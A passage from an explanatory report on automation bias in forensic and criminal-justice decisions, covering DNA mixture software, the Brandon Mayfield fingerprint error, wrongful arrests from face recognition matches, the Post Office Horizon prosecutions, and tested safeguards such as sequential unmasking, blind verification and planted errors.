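The software let analysts interpret tiny samples containing DNA from several people, and it changed how they handled exclusions. Previously, an analyst who thought a suspect did not fit the sample would exclude him without running a program. Now, one said, they run every comparison and use the likelihood ratio to see which explanation has more support. A senior analyst said that a change in FBI guidelines around 2012 meant the laboratory needed a statistic to report a comparison. Without one, it would have to call the mixture inconclusive.

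The analysts gave conflicting accounts of their own expertise. They often described STRmix as just a tool, like a calculator, and said the analyst made the final decision. But they also said they could not complete most cases without it, and they used it to settle arguments about how to interpret evidence, which a calculator would not normally do. One analyst explained, "Someone can't get offended when you disagree because STRmix said it."

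If a result looked wrong, analysts might run the program again, give it more time, amplify more of the DNA or reconsider the number of contributors. In one two-person mixture, an analyst saw that one person had clearly left most of the DNA, but STRmix could not find this main contributor. The laboratory's protocol did not allow the analyst to interpret the mixture by hand, so the analyst changed the program's starting proportions from 50–50 to 90–10, after which it could proceed.

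Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues call this work "repair". It can correct real failures, and it shows that the analysts were paying attention. But an analyst who checks only surprising results will miss errors that fit her expectations. If she changes the settings until the program's result matches what she expected, that result is no longer an independent check on her judgement, though a court that hears only the final likelihood ratio may think it is.

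The analysts remained responsible for results they could not fully explain. Several people handled each sample at different stages, but one analyst had to testify for the whole laboratory. Lawyers could ask her about statistics and programming choices outside her training. The defence lawyer recalled a witness who was so afraid of misstating the likelihood ratio that she kept reading the same passage from her report.

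These accounts come from one laboratory and from people used to defending their work in court. Analysts have a professional interest in saying that they control the result, and defence lawyers have one in stressing the software's influence. The analysts' descriptions of repairs are more informative than either side's general claims because they cover particular steps the analysts took.

### Why forensic examiners oppose algorithms

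Examiners who compare fingerprints and other patterns have been slower to accept statistical software. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe reactions ranging from passive scepticism to outright opposition, and say that many examiners prefer to rely on experience. They argue that both sides wrongly treat the choice as all or nothing, with opponents pointing to individual failures of algorithms and supporters dismissing the opposition as irrational. Swofford and Champod propose introducing algorithms in stages, beginning with checks on conclusions examiners have already reached.

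They look to medicine and psychology for an explanation. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical predictions consistently outperformed those of skilled professionals. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians still objected that these methods were dehumanising and ignored individual circumstances. Meehl and his colleague William Grove suspected that clinicians also feared for their jobs and their self-image, but thought that poor scientific education was probably the biggest cause. Many doctors resisted evidence-based medicine in the 1990s for similar reasons, although nearly every medical school now teaches it.

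Swofford and Champod use clinicians as a proxy for fingerprint examiners. The comparison is useful, but it does not establish why examiners object, because they get much less feedback on their mistakes than doctors do. Some objections are also reasonable. A statistical model may fit an unusual case badly, and an examiner who defers to it can deprive the court of an independent opinion.

The experts in Cole and Sola's 2025 article pointed to practical obstacles, so attitudes may have softened since 2021. But interviews with experts cannot show how many working examiners have changed their minds. Practice also seems able to change without much persuasion, since analysts at the DNA laboratory needed a statistic once the guidelines called for one.

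### What users and jurors understand

Stewart and Kukucka report that many agencies do not require training in facial recognition and that few of the people who run searches have received it, consistent with the figure of 5 per cent for FBI agents. The DNA analysts, by contrast, took oral examinations and practised testifying in mock trials. Even so, TrueAllele's developer told a court that the main barrier to the program's wider acceptance was the difficulty of teaching analysts enough about it to testify.

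Training figures record who attended a course but don't measure how well they match faces. The Australian passport officers used their software every day and did no better than untrained participants. But even a course that doesn't improve people's ability to match faces could teach them that a similarity score of 98 does not mean a 98 per cent chance of a match.

Jurors have still less opportunity to learn. One DNA analyst said that jurors showed little interest in testing or quality control and mainly wanted to know whether the defendant matched. Laboratories avoid the word "match", partly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. If one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, a city of five million will contain about five such people. A juror commits the fallacy if he hears "one in a million" and takes this to be the chance that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant.

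A likelihood ratio avoids the word "match", but jurors can misread it in much the same way. They may also not know how much the ratio depends on the laboratory's choices. STRmix gives a slightly different ratio each time it runs, and the laboratory reported only one. The defence lawyer said the laboratory had refused to repeat an analysis with a different number of contributors when a defence expert disagreed with the number it had assumed. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted STRmix evidence but warned that a single likelihood ratio could confuse a jury.

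These are the impressions of analysts, lawyers and judges, who do not hear jurors deliberate. A mock-jury experiment could measure understanding directly by asking people for the odds before and after they hear the evidence. A juror who starts at odds of 1 to 100 and accepts a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should end at 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. An answer of 99.9 per cent would suggest that the juror had mistaken the ratio for the final odds, while 50 per cent would give the evidence too little weight. Researchers could also tell some jurors that the ratio came from software and others that it came from an analyst, to see whether the source affects how persuasive it is.

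### Does scepticism predict independent judgement?

People's stated opinions of a tool seem to be a poor guide to how they use it. Esthappan's judges could list the scores' faults but still turned to them when short of time. The DNA analysts called STRmix just a tool but depended on it for most of their cases. The Dane County commissioner, by contrast, praised the Public Safety Assessment but rejected about a quarter of its recommendations.

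One explanation is that people form a general opinion of a tool when they have time to think, but use it when they are tired, rushed or afraid of blame. Doubting a tool in general also doesn't help them identify which outputs are wrong. Judge Brown, for example, makes a habit of investigating high scores, but he could still be misled by a score that was wrongly low.

Self-reports have some value. In Green and Chen's first experiment, people judged their own reliance on the score fairly well, but they were describing a task they had just finished, which is easier than predicting how one will behave over years of work. None of the interview studies measured both a person's attitude to a tool and its effect on that person's decisions. Researchers could do so in a randomised trial like Utah's by asking judges beforehand what they think of the scores, then comparing how much the scores change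 the decisions of sceptics and enthusiasts.

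## Case reports of wrongful arrest and conviction

A case report can trace a single mistake from a computer's first output to an arrest or verdict, which most experiments and surveys cannot do. One of the most thorough investigations concerns Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid print

Bombs on trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent pictures of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) draws on interviews with about 70 people to reconstruct how the FBI wrongly identified one of the prints as Mayfield's.

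Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked the features of one print and ran it through the bureau's AFIS, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. The system returned up to 20 candidates from each of three databases. Mayfield was fourth on one of the lists. His prints were in the system because police had taken them in 1985, when he was a teenager, after an arrest that led to no conviction. The man who had left the print, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the system, so every candidate was wrong, but Green had no way of knowing this.

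Green found as many as ten points where the two prints agreed unusually well. This similarity was real, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten points to identify Daoud. But Green then reexamined the murky parts of the mark and began to see further features that Mayfield's clear print had suggested to him. The FBI's examiners came to believe they had at least 15 matching points. They also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which matched Daoud's finger.

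The upper left part of the mark did not match Mayfield's fingerprint. Under the FBI's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out a match. The examiners explained the difference as a second touch, possibly by another person, although the ridges continued smoothly across the gap.

Two people then confirmed the match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, knew that Green had already declared a match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed without making a full comparison himself. He later said that the upper left area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", and that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to finish. Since becoming unit chief in 2001, Wieners had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier,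 although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. One reason was that Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, also matched the print to Mayfield, even though he faced no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues. This is a weak reason, because the court had asked Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew what the FBI had concluded.

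Spanish police reported on 13 April that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without first finding out why, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Meanwhile, agents were watching Mayfield around the clock. They found nothing that tied him to the bombings and no record of foreign travel, but they did not treat this as a reason to doubt the match. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". Others supposed that he had touched the bag in the United States or had travelled under a false name.

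The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. On 19 May the Spanish police named Daoud, and the court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in jail.

Some members of an international panel that reviewed the case blamed the examiners' faith in the computer. The Inspector General disagreed because Mayfield was only fourth on the list of candidates, and Green had rejected all the candidates from the other two databases and found no match for at least seven other prints. Green also knew that most searches find no match.

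This is a good answer to the claim that Green deferred to the computer, but the search contributed to the error in another way. Dror and Wertheim point out that only a system that can search tens of millions of prints could have found one so similar. The examiners seem to have given the ten matching points the weight they would have deserved if detectives had found Mayfield another way.

Mayfield was a Muslim who had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The laboratory did not know this when it declared the match, so his background cannot explain the original error. The examiners did know by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners admitted that they might have looked again more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. Contextual bias therefore probably made the examiners less likely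 to correct the mistake.

### From a face search to a photo line-up

In the first American case of this kind to attract wide attention, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. According to the lawsuit he later brought, state police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned his old driving licence photograph. They passed it on with a warning that it was a lead, not a positive identification. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed them to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the video, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same footage. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

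A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that arose in some other way. Suppose witnesses pick the real thief 60 per cent of the time when his picture is there, and pick an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if he looks no more like the thief than the others in the line-up do. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. But if software found the suspect by searching millions of photographs for someone who looks like the thief, witnesses might pick him 50 per cent of the time even if he is innocent. The pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if he is guilty, and a court that gives it the usual weight counts the same resemblance twice.

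A second witness doesn't solve the problem. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a face match for Robert Dillon. The AI Incident Database reports that he lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never visited the city. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of similar photographs. According to Biometric Update, police cited these identifications when they denied that face recognition was the only reason for his arrest. On the figures above, two such identifications would be at most 1.44 times as probable if the suspect were guilty as if he were innocent.

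At least seven of the known wrongful arrests followed this route, according to Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams. Under the settlement of his case, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Face recognition searches in the city have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

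### Arrests with no real corroboration

In other cases, police did not hold a line-up. Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, was babysitting in July 2025 when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* and Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026) describe the lawsuit she filed in September 2026.

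According to her complaint, police ran the photograph from the thief's fake identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which returned Lipps as a match. The Fargo detective presented this to the court as a positive identification without checking travel or financial records that would have placed her 1,200 miles away. He also overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the security footage did not have. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after more than five months. By then she had lost her home and car.

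These are mostly one side's allegations, but the city admitted in March 2026 that its investigators had made errors. The city's police acted on the software's false match. According to the complaint, police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating related thefts, reviewed the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

People can also pass on a match without its warnings. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom the ACLU also represents, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the fraudster had been "recognized" as a suspect in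 the first county's case.

Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, could have been there, and did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant. She spent six months in jail in 2021. To the second and third counties, Williams was a woman already under investigation rather than an unexplained search result, a small example of what Dror calls a bias snowball.

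In September 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. The officer continued to rely on the match even though Killinger carried a valid driving licence in his own name, and suggested that an employee of the state licensing office might have conspired to supply it. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a detective later compared video of the two men and saw that they were different people. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at about 10 per cent, while a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, some with similarity scores of 100 per cent.

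Written policies did not prevent these arrests. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads, but a detective allegedly relied solely on a match when he had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective.

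### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The largest known group of miscarriages of justice involving a computer's output came from Horizon, an ordinary accounting system made by Fujitsu. The British Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed agents, compared their cash and stock with the balance that Horizon calculated. If a bug made that balance too high, money seemed to be missing.

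The Post Office insisted that subpostmasters make up such shortfalls. Many paid from their savings. Some signed accounts they knew did not balance in order to keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office could also prosecute cases itself, so the supposed victim investigated the crime and decided whether to charge. Prosecutors treated Horizon's figure as proof of a loss. Subpostmasters who blamed the computer usually could not get the data to show it was at fault, and the courts presumed that computers work properly.

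A shortfall is weaker evidence of theft than it looks. If a fault creates a large false loss in one branch in 1,000 each year, and theft causes a large real loss equally often, a network of 12,000 branches would have 12 false losses and 12 real ones a year. Based on the shortfall alone, the chance that a particular subpostmaster with such a loss had stolen anything would be at most 50%.

Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

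In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025, mainly covering the harm to victims and compensation. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept claiming that Horizon's data were accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

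Lloyd reports that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to about 14,000 people by the end of September 2026. Around 14 times as many people were paid as were wrongly prosecuted, so counting only court cases leaves out most of the people Horizon harmed. An earlier accounting program, Capture, was probably faulty too, and in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software that branches had used before Horizon.

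### Separating automation bias from other causes

The allegations about the arrests of Lipps and Osorio fit automation bias well in the strict sense of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Mayfield's case fits poorly, because the examiners compared the prints in great detail. They erred by letting one print influence how they read the other.

Even where police did not check a match, the software may not be the reason. A detective who arrests a stranger on an unconfirmed face match might do the same after an anonymous phone call. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels swayed volunteers equally whether they were attributed to a computer or a person. To show that software made the investigation worse, researchers would have to compare how the same detectives handle leads from software and from people. West Fargo's decision suggests that a police department's standards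 matter a great deal, though it is only one example.

Withheld evidence is a different problem from overreliance. If police do not mention a face search, the judge who signs the warrant cannot consider how reliable it was. Jurors who trusted Horizon while the Post Office hid its faults may have reasoned sensibly from what they heard. Giving them the error records would have helped more than warning them about automation bias.

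When institutions protect themselves, mistakes tend to continue after somebody has noticed them. The clearest example is the Post Office, which defended Horizon for years while evidence of faults accumulated. The order to the Reno detective may be another example, although the reason for it is unclear. The Inspector General attributed the FBI's reply to the Spanish police mainly to overconfidence in the laboratory's examiners rather than self-protection.

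These causes also work together, so nobody can divide the blame neatly between them. Fargo police would have had no reason to suspect Lipps without the false match, and the match would have done her little harm if they had checked where she was at the time of the crime.

### How many cases are there?

At least 16 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a face match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a New York University research centre, whom Attack of the Fanboy cited in September 2026. No official register exists, and counts differ. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in spring 2026, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March. In June, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called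 Dillon the fifteenth, although he was already among the ACLU's 14.

The ACLU's count of known cases doubled from seven in 2024 to 14 about two years later. This does not show that wrongful arrests became twice as common, because some cases took years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU added her case only in 2026. Of the 14 arrests, two were in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025.

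Most of the people on these lists are black. Part of the reason may be that many face recognition algorithms make more false matches for black people, as tests have shown, although Biometric Update notes that the best recent algorithms show very small differences. Police may also search for black suspects more often, or hold more of their photographs. Sixteen cases are too few to separate these explanations.

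The cases prove that a false match can get past detectives, witnesses and judges and put an innocent person in jail. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody seems to publish national totals of face recognition searches or the arrests that follow. They also cannot show whether face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents, for instance by directing police away from a suspect whom an eyewitness has wrongly named.

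The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a wrongful arrest is less likely to become known if the innocent person can't prove the mistake. Lipps, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and at least one other person on the ACLU's list lived far from the crime, and Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. A man who lived two streets from a robbery and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to clear his name. If he pleaded guilty to get a shorter sentence, his case would probably count as one that face recognition had helped to solve.

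## Tests of safeguards

The retired examiner who verified the Mayfield print knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The detectives who compared Kimberlee Williams's photograph with the fraudster's had already heard that face recognition had picked her out. Several safeguards change what the person checking knows, or when she learns it. Others try to help her use the same information better, through warnings, explanations or training. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but mostly on volunteers rather than on the professionals who would use them.

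### Examining the evidence first

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, and their co-authors set out linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which examiners judge the evidence first and see potentially biasing information later. A face comparison could go like this:

1. The examiner sees only the still from the robbery. She records the features she can make out, such as the shape of an ear, and whether the picture is good enough to compare.
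2. She sees the candidate's photograph without his name, criminal record or similarity score. She compares the two faces and records her opinion and how sure she is.
3. If she needs anything else, such as the date of the photograph, she receives it now. She records any change of opinion and the reason for it.

She never learns whether the man has confessed, because a confession reveals nothing about his face.

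The first step guards against circular reasoning. If the examiner notices a scar in a blurred patch of the still only after seeing one on the candidate, her notes will show that order, and a court can give the scar less weight. The procedure also limits how far she may revise her first description. According to Dror, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order after the Mayfield error, partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning.

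In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general, including those with no suspect's print or face to compare. They start from evidence that the order in which people receive information can change their decisions. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A detective, for instance, would watch the security video before reading what the eyewitnesses said.

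The criteria can conflict. A similarity score is relevant and fairly objective, but it biases the examiner, so somebody has to decide when to show it. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a tool to help laboratories make such choices. Somebody other than the examiner also has to withhold the information, which is difficult in a small police department where one detective runs the search and compares the faces.

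### Withholding information or only delaying it

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested how the order of information affects risk assessment. Their 308 participants, most of whom had no experience of such work, watched a short video about a risk scale for men convicted of sexual offences. They then applied part of the scale to a fictitious man imprisoned for raping a colleague. The researchers told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk, with a 12 per cent chance of a new violent or sexual offence within five years. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be lower than the scale's, the same or higher.

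One group read only the facts that the scale required. Before using the scale, a second group also read details that made the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. A third group read the same details after using the scale but before giving their own assessment.

Forty-eight per cent of those who never saw the extra details departed from the scale's result, compared with 76 per cent of those who saw them at the start and 72 per cent of those who saw them later. At least 95 per cent of the departures in each group were upward. Withholding the details therefore greatly reduced departures, but delaying them had little or no effect. The results were about 7.5 times more probable if the delay had no effect than if it helped.

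Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who both helped develop the expanded method or its tools, objected that the method would exclude irrelevant information altogether. They also pointed out that real experts do not learn the correct score. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) say that psychologists who assess offenders usually have little or no guidance on which information to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant details. They add that German law requires these experts to assess each case individually.

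The experiment suggests that reading a file in a better order may not be enough. But it left out a central part of the method, because participants did not record their own view of the man's risk before they read the damaging details. A fingerprint examiner who follows the full procedure has an earlier opinion on record, which a court can use even if she later changes her mind. Oberlader and Verschuere agree that researchers still need to test the recording of changes and to test the method with experts.

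### Judging before the machine does

In two experiments, Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge better if they commit themselves before seeing a machine's answer. In one, 150 people from Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements. All the statements in a case pointed the same way, towards guilt or innocence, though two were less clear than the rest. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

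Half of the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) and then saw the system's rating, which they could confirm or change. The other half did these steps in the opposite order, as officials usually do. When the system was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right in their own judgement, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

The advantage mostly disappeared at the next step. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong rating, but only 32 (43.2 per cent) were right when they confirmed or changed their judgement. This was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group at the same step.

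Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the system's wrong rating, while another 67 settled on "medium". Some of those 67 would have been unsure anyway, but the fall from 49 to 32 shows that a wrong rating can do harm by making people hesitate. This effect would not show up in a study that counted only people who adopted the wrong rating.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants judged nine cases with clearer evidence, giving their own estimate of the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the system suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the system's rating gave an average of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had already seen it. But the two groups again did about equally well when they confirmed or changed the system's ratings. Only 31.3 per cent of those who judged first and 29.5 per cent of the others were right in all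 three cases where the system was wrong.

Other researchers describe judging first as forced reflection, meant to stop people from quickly accepting the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first followed it less and did better than those who saw its answer at the start, though it still influenced them somewhat. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, people who predicted first also made slightly more accurate final predictions. The participants in both experiments were laypeople.

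An agency that asks for a first judgement and then uses only the revised one may therefore gain little. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide, the machine should provide a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement. This protects the first judgement but takes more time. If the examiner is 85 per cent accurate and the tool 95 per cent, as in the earlier example, the third party would have to review nearly one case in five.

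### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

A laboratory can also change what the search system displays. Stewart and Kukucka report that some examiners want "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison". The examiner would then have to judge the prints or faces without a score to rely on, and would have no reason to favour the candidate listed first.

Only modest evidence suggests that hiding scores would prevent wrong identifications. In the covert fingerprint study, spreading the scores further apart did not significantly change how many matches examiners missed. In Stewart and Kukucka's study, random scores did not change whom the volunteers chose.

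Evidence from another field adds to the concern. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers marked the same student paper. Some saw a report from a fictitious detector that put the paper's AI content at 7 per cent, and others saw a figure of 87 per cent. The teachers who saw the higher figure gave lower marks, including for originality and logical structure. These were professionals doing a familiar task, but they marked only one paper, and few had used a detector before. Teachers may also have reason to think a machine-written paper less original, so some of the effect may not be bias.

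Permanently hiding the score throws away information, because a true match usually scores higher than a stranger's print. The software could instead show the score only after the examiner has recorded her opinion. This would take very little extra time and follow the logic of sequential unmasking.

Shuffling the candidate list makes more work for an examiner who may stop once she finds the match. If the true match usually comes first in the original list, she often needs only one comparison. In a shuffled list of 20 that contains the match, she needs 10.5 on average. Shuffling adds no comparisons if the laboratory already requires her to compare every candidate.

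An examiner might also miss more matches if the list is shuffled. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, shuffling raised the odds of missing a true match by nearly half, though it also changed the scores shown beside the prints. If examiners miss a quarter of true matches in ranked lists, an increase of that size would make them miss about a third in shuffled ones. Without clearer evidence that shuffling prevents false identifications, a laboratory would take a considerable risk by shuffling every list.

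### Known-innocent fillers

In an evidence line-up, an examiner compares the mark with the suspect's print and with prints from people who could not have left it, rather than with the suspect's print alone. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* lists evidence line-ups among the ways to reduce bias. The examiner does not know which print belongs to the suspect, so a detective's suspicion cannot steer her towards him. The laboratory can also tell that she has made a mistake if she picks one of the other people's prints.

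Suppose an examiner is given six prints, one from the suspect and five fillers, and is wrongly inclined to find a match. If the examiner is equally likely to choose any of the six, five of every six mistakes will fall on fillers, where the laboratory can catch them. This requires all six prints to be about equally similar to the mark. If the suspect was found by searching millions of prints and the fillers are random, his print will look much more like the mark than theirs, and most of the mistakes will fall on him. Good fillers would have to come from the same kind of search, and the laboratory would need to be certain that none of the people they came from had left the mark.

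An examiner also has to make six comparisons instead of one, and may become more cautious and miss more true matches. Dror and Wertheim's study supports using known non-matches to measure errors, since they could count 102 false identifications by working examiners only because they knew which prints did not match. But they did not compare examiners who had fillers with examiners who saw a single suspect's print, so the study does not show that fillers prevent errors.

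### Blind verification

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one concluded. The case for it rests largely on evidence that knowing an earlier conclusion can sway a person's judgement. In Howard and colleagues' face experiment, labels from another person swayed volunteers as much as labels from a computer. In the FBI unit that examined the Mayfield print, the chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier.

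If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess the first examiner's conclusion when the file arrives, even if the laboratory has hidden that examiner's name and notes. The laboratory therefore has to include comparisons that the first examiner judged to be exclusions or inconclusive. Adding one of these for every identification would double the number of verifications.

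Blind verification can also lead a laboratory to report fewer true matches. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, which used poor marks, examiners missed 27.4 per cent of true matches. If two examiners missed matches independently at that rate, and the laboratory reported a match only when both found it, the laboratory would miss about 47 per cent. If a third blind examiner settled every disagreement, it would miss about 18 per cent, fewer than one examiner working alone, but the first two examiners would disagree on about 40 per cent of the true matches.

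The benefit is much better protection against false identifications. Examiners in that experiment wrongly declared a match in fewer than one comparison in 1,000. If two examiners' errors were independent, both would wrongly declare a match in fewer than one comparison in a million. Real examiners would make the same mistake more often than that because a close look-alike can fool both, as probably happened with Mayfield. These are calculations, and a laboratory would need a trial with its own staff to measure the actual benefits and drawbacks.

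### Warnings

Users who receive a warning still see the machine's output but are asked to be careful with it. The cautions that Wisconsin requires after *Loomis* are one example.

Broad instructions to disregard information have a poor record. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis of 8,474 participants by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they were told to ignore it. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score faces a similar difficulty, although she is supposed to give the score less weight rather than disregard it.

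A specific accuracy figure may work better. When Kokje and colleagues gave volunteers a lower accuracy figure for a face-matching algorithm, the volunteers were misled less by its mistakes but also benefited less from its correct advice. The figure reduced their overall trust in the algorithm without helping them spot its errors. Such a warning is useful when people trust a tool too much, but harmful when they already trust it too little.

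Courts and agencies often do not provide even this information. Agudo and colleagues report that only 18 per cent of the prisoners whom Catalonia's RisCanvi system rated high risk went on to reoffend. The system does not display this figure, so the officials who use it probably do not know it. A line beside the rating that said "about 18 in 100 people with this rating reoffend" would help them decide how much weight to give it, which a general statement about the limits of algorithms does not.

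### Explanations

An explanation can help people notice a mistake, but it can also give them more reasons to believe it. Explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations in the three studies that Worledge and colleagues cite, and did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's larger experiment. Links to the underlying evidence, however, may reduce overreliance.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier for the user to check than others. If a program marks a creditor's lawsuit as filed too late and links to the page with the last payment date, a court clerk can confirm this in seconds. If it shows that missed court dates raised a defendant's score by two points, a judge can confirm that the defendant missed court but cannot tell whether two points is the right amount.

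Du and colleagues' experiment included something like an explanation. For half of the teachers, the report highlighted four sentences in red as passages to review. The sentences were conventional phrases with no obvious errors. The highlighting changed the effect of the detector's figure on several measures, including the percentage mark and originality, but not on the teachers' overall rating out of ten. Du and colleagues suggest that teachers may have treated the highlighted sentences as concrete evidence for the figure. If so, the highlighting made the figure seem better supported but gave teachers no real way to check it.

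In fingerprint comparison, the examiner should mark the features of a smudged print herself before she sees the points where the software matched it to another print. If she saw the software's points first, she could check each one quickly, but she would be looking for those points in the smudged print, which is the circular reasoning that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent.

### Training and planted errors

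Training should help people use a tool correctly, but those who do can still be influenced by irrelevant details. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, everyone answered two quiz questions about the introductory video correctly, yet a quarter of them made a mistake when they applied the scale. Among those who applied it correctly, 82 per cent of the people who saw irrelevant, damaging details at the start departed from its result, compared with 41 per cent of those who never saw them.

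Swofford and Champod want forensic examiners to learn about probability as well as the particular software, and to pass a competency test before they use it on real cases. They also recommend regular proficiency tests and audits afterwards. This is sensible, but experience with a tool is not evidence of skill. The Australian passport officers did no better than untrained participants.

Planted errors offer more direct practice. A manager inserts cases in which the tool is wrong, checks whether staff notice, and removes those cases before anyone acts on them. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, an examiner who handles 1,000 a year will see only about five errors. Adding 20 planted errors would give her five times as many chances to find a mistake. She would also learn when she had missed a planted error, whereas in casework she seldom finds out.

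Planting occasional mistakes in the advice might keep people alert. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching study, participants made more errors with wrong labels after a round in which every label had been right. But that does not establish that planted mistakes would reduce errors, and staff who saw too many might begin to distrust good advice.

Planted errors are a slow way to measure one person's performance. If an examiner catches 18 of 20, her true success rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 99 per cent. A laboratory would learn more by pooling the results of all its examiners.

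### How much to let the algorithm decide

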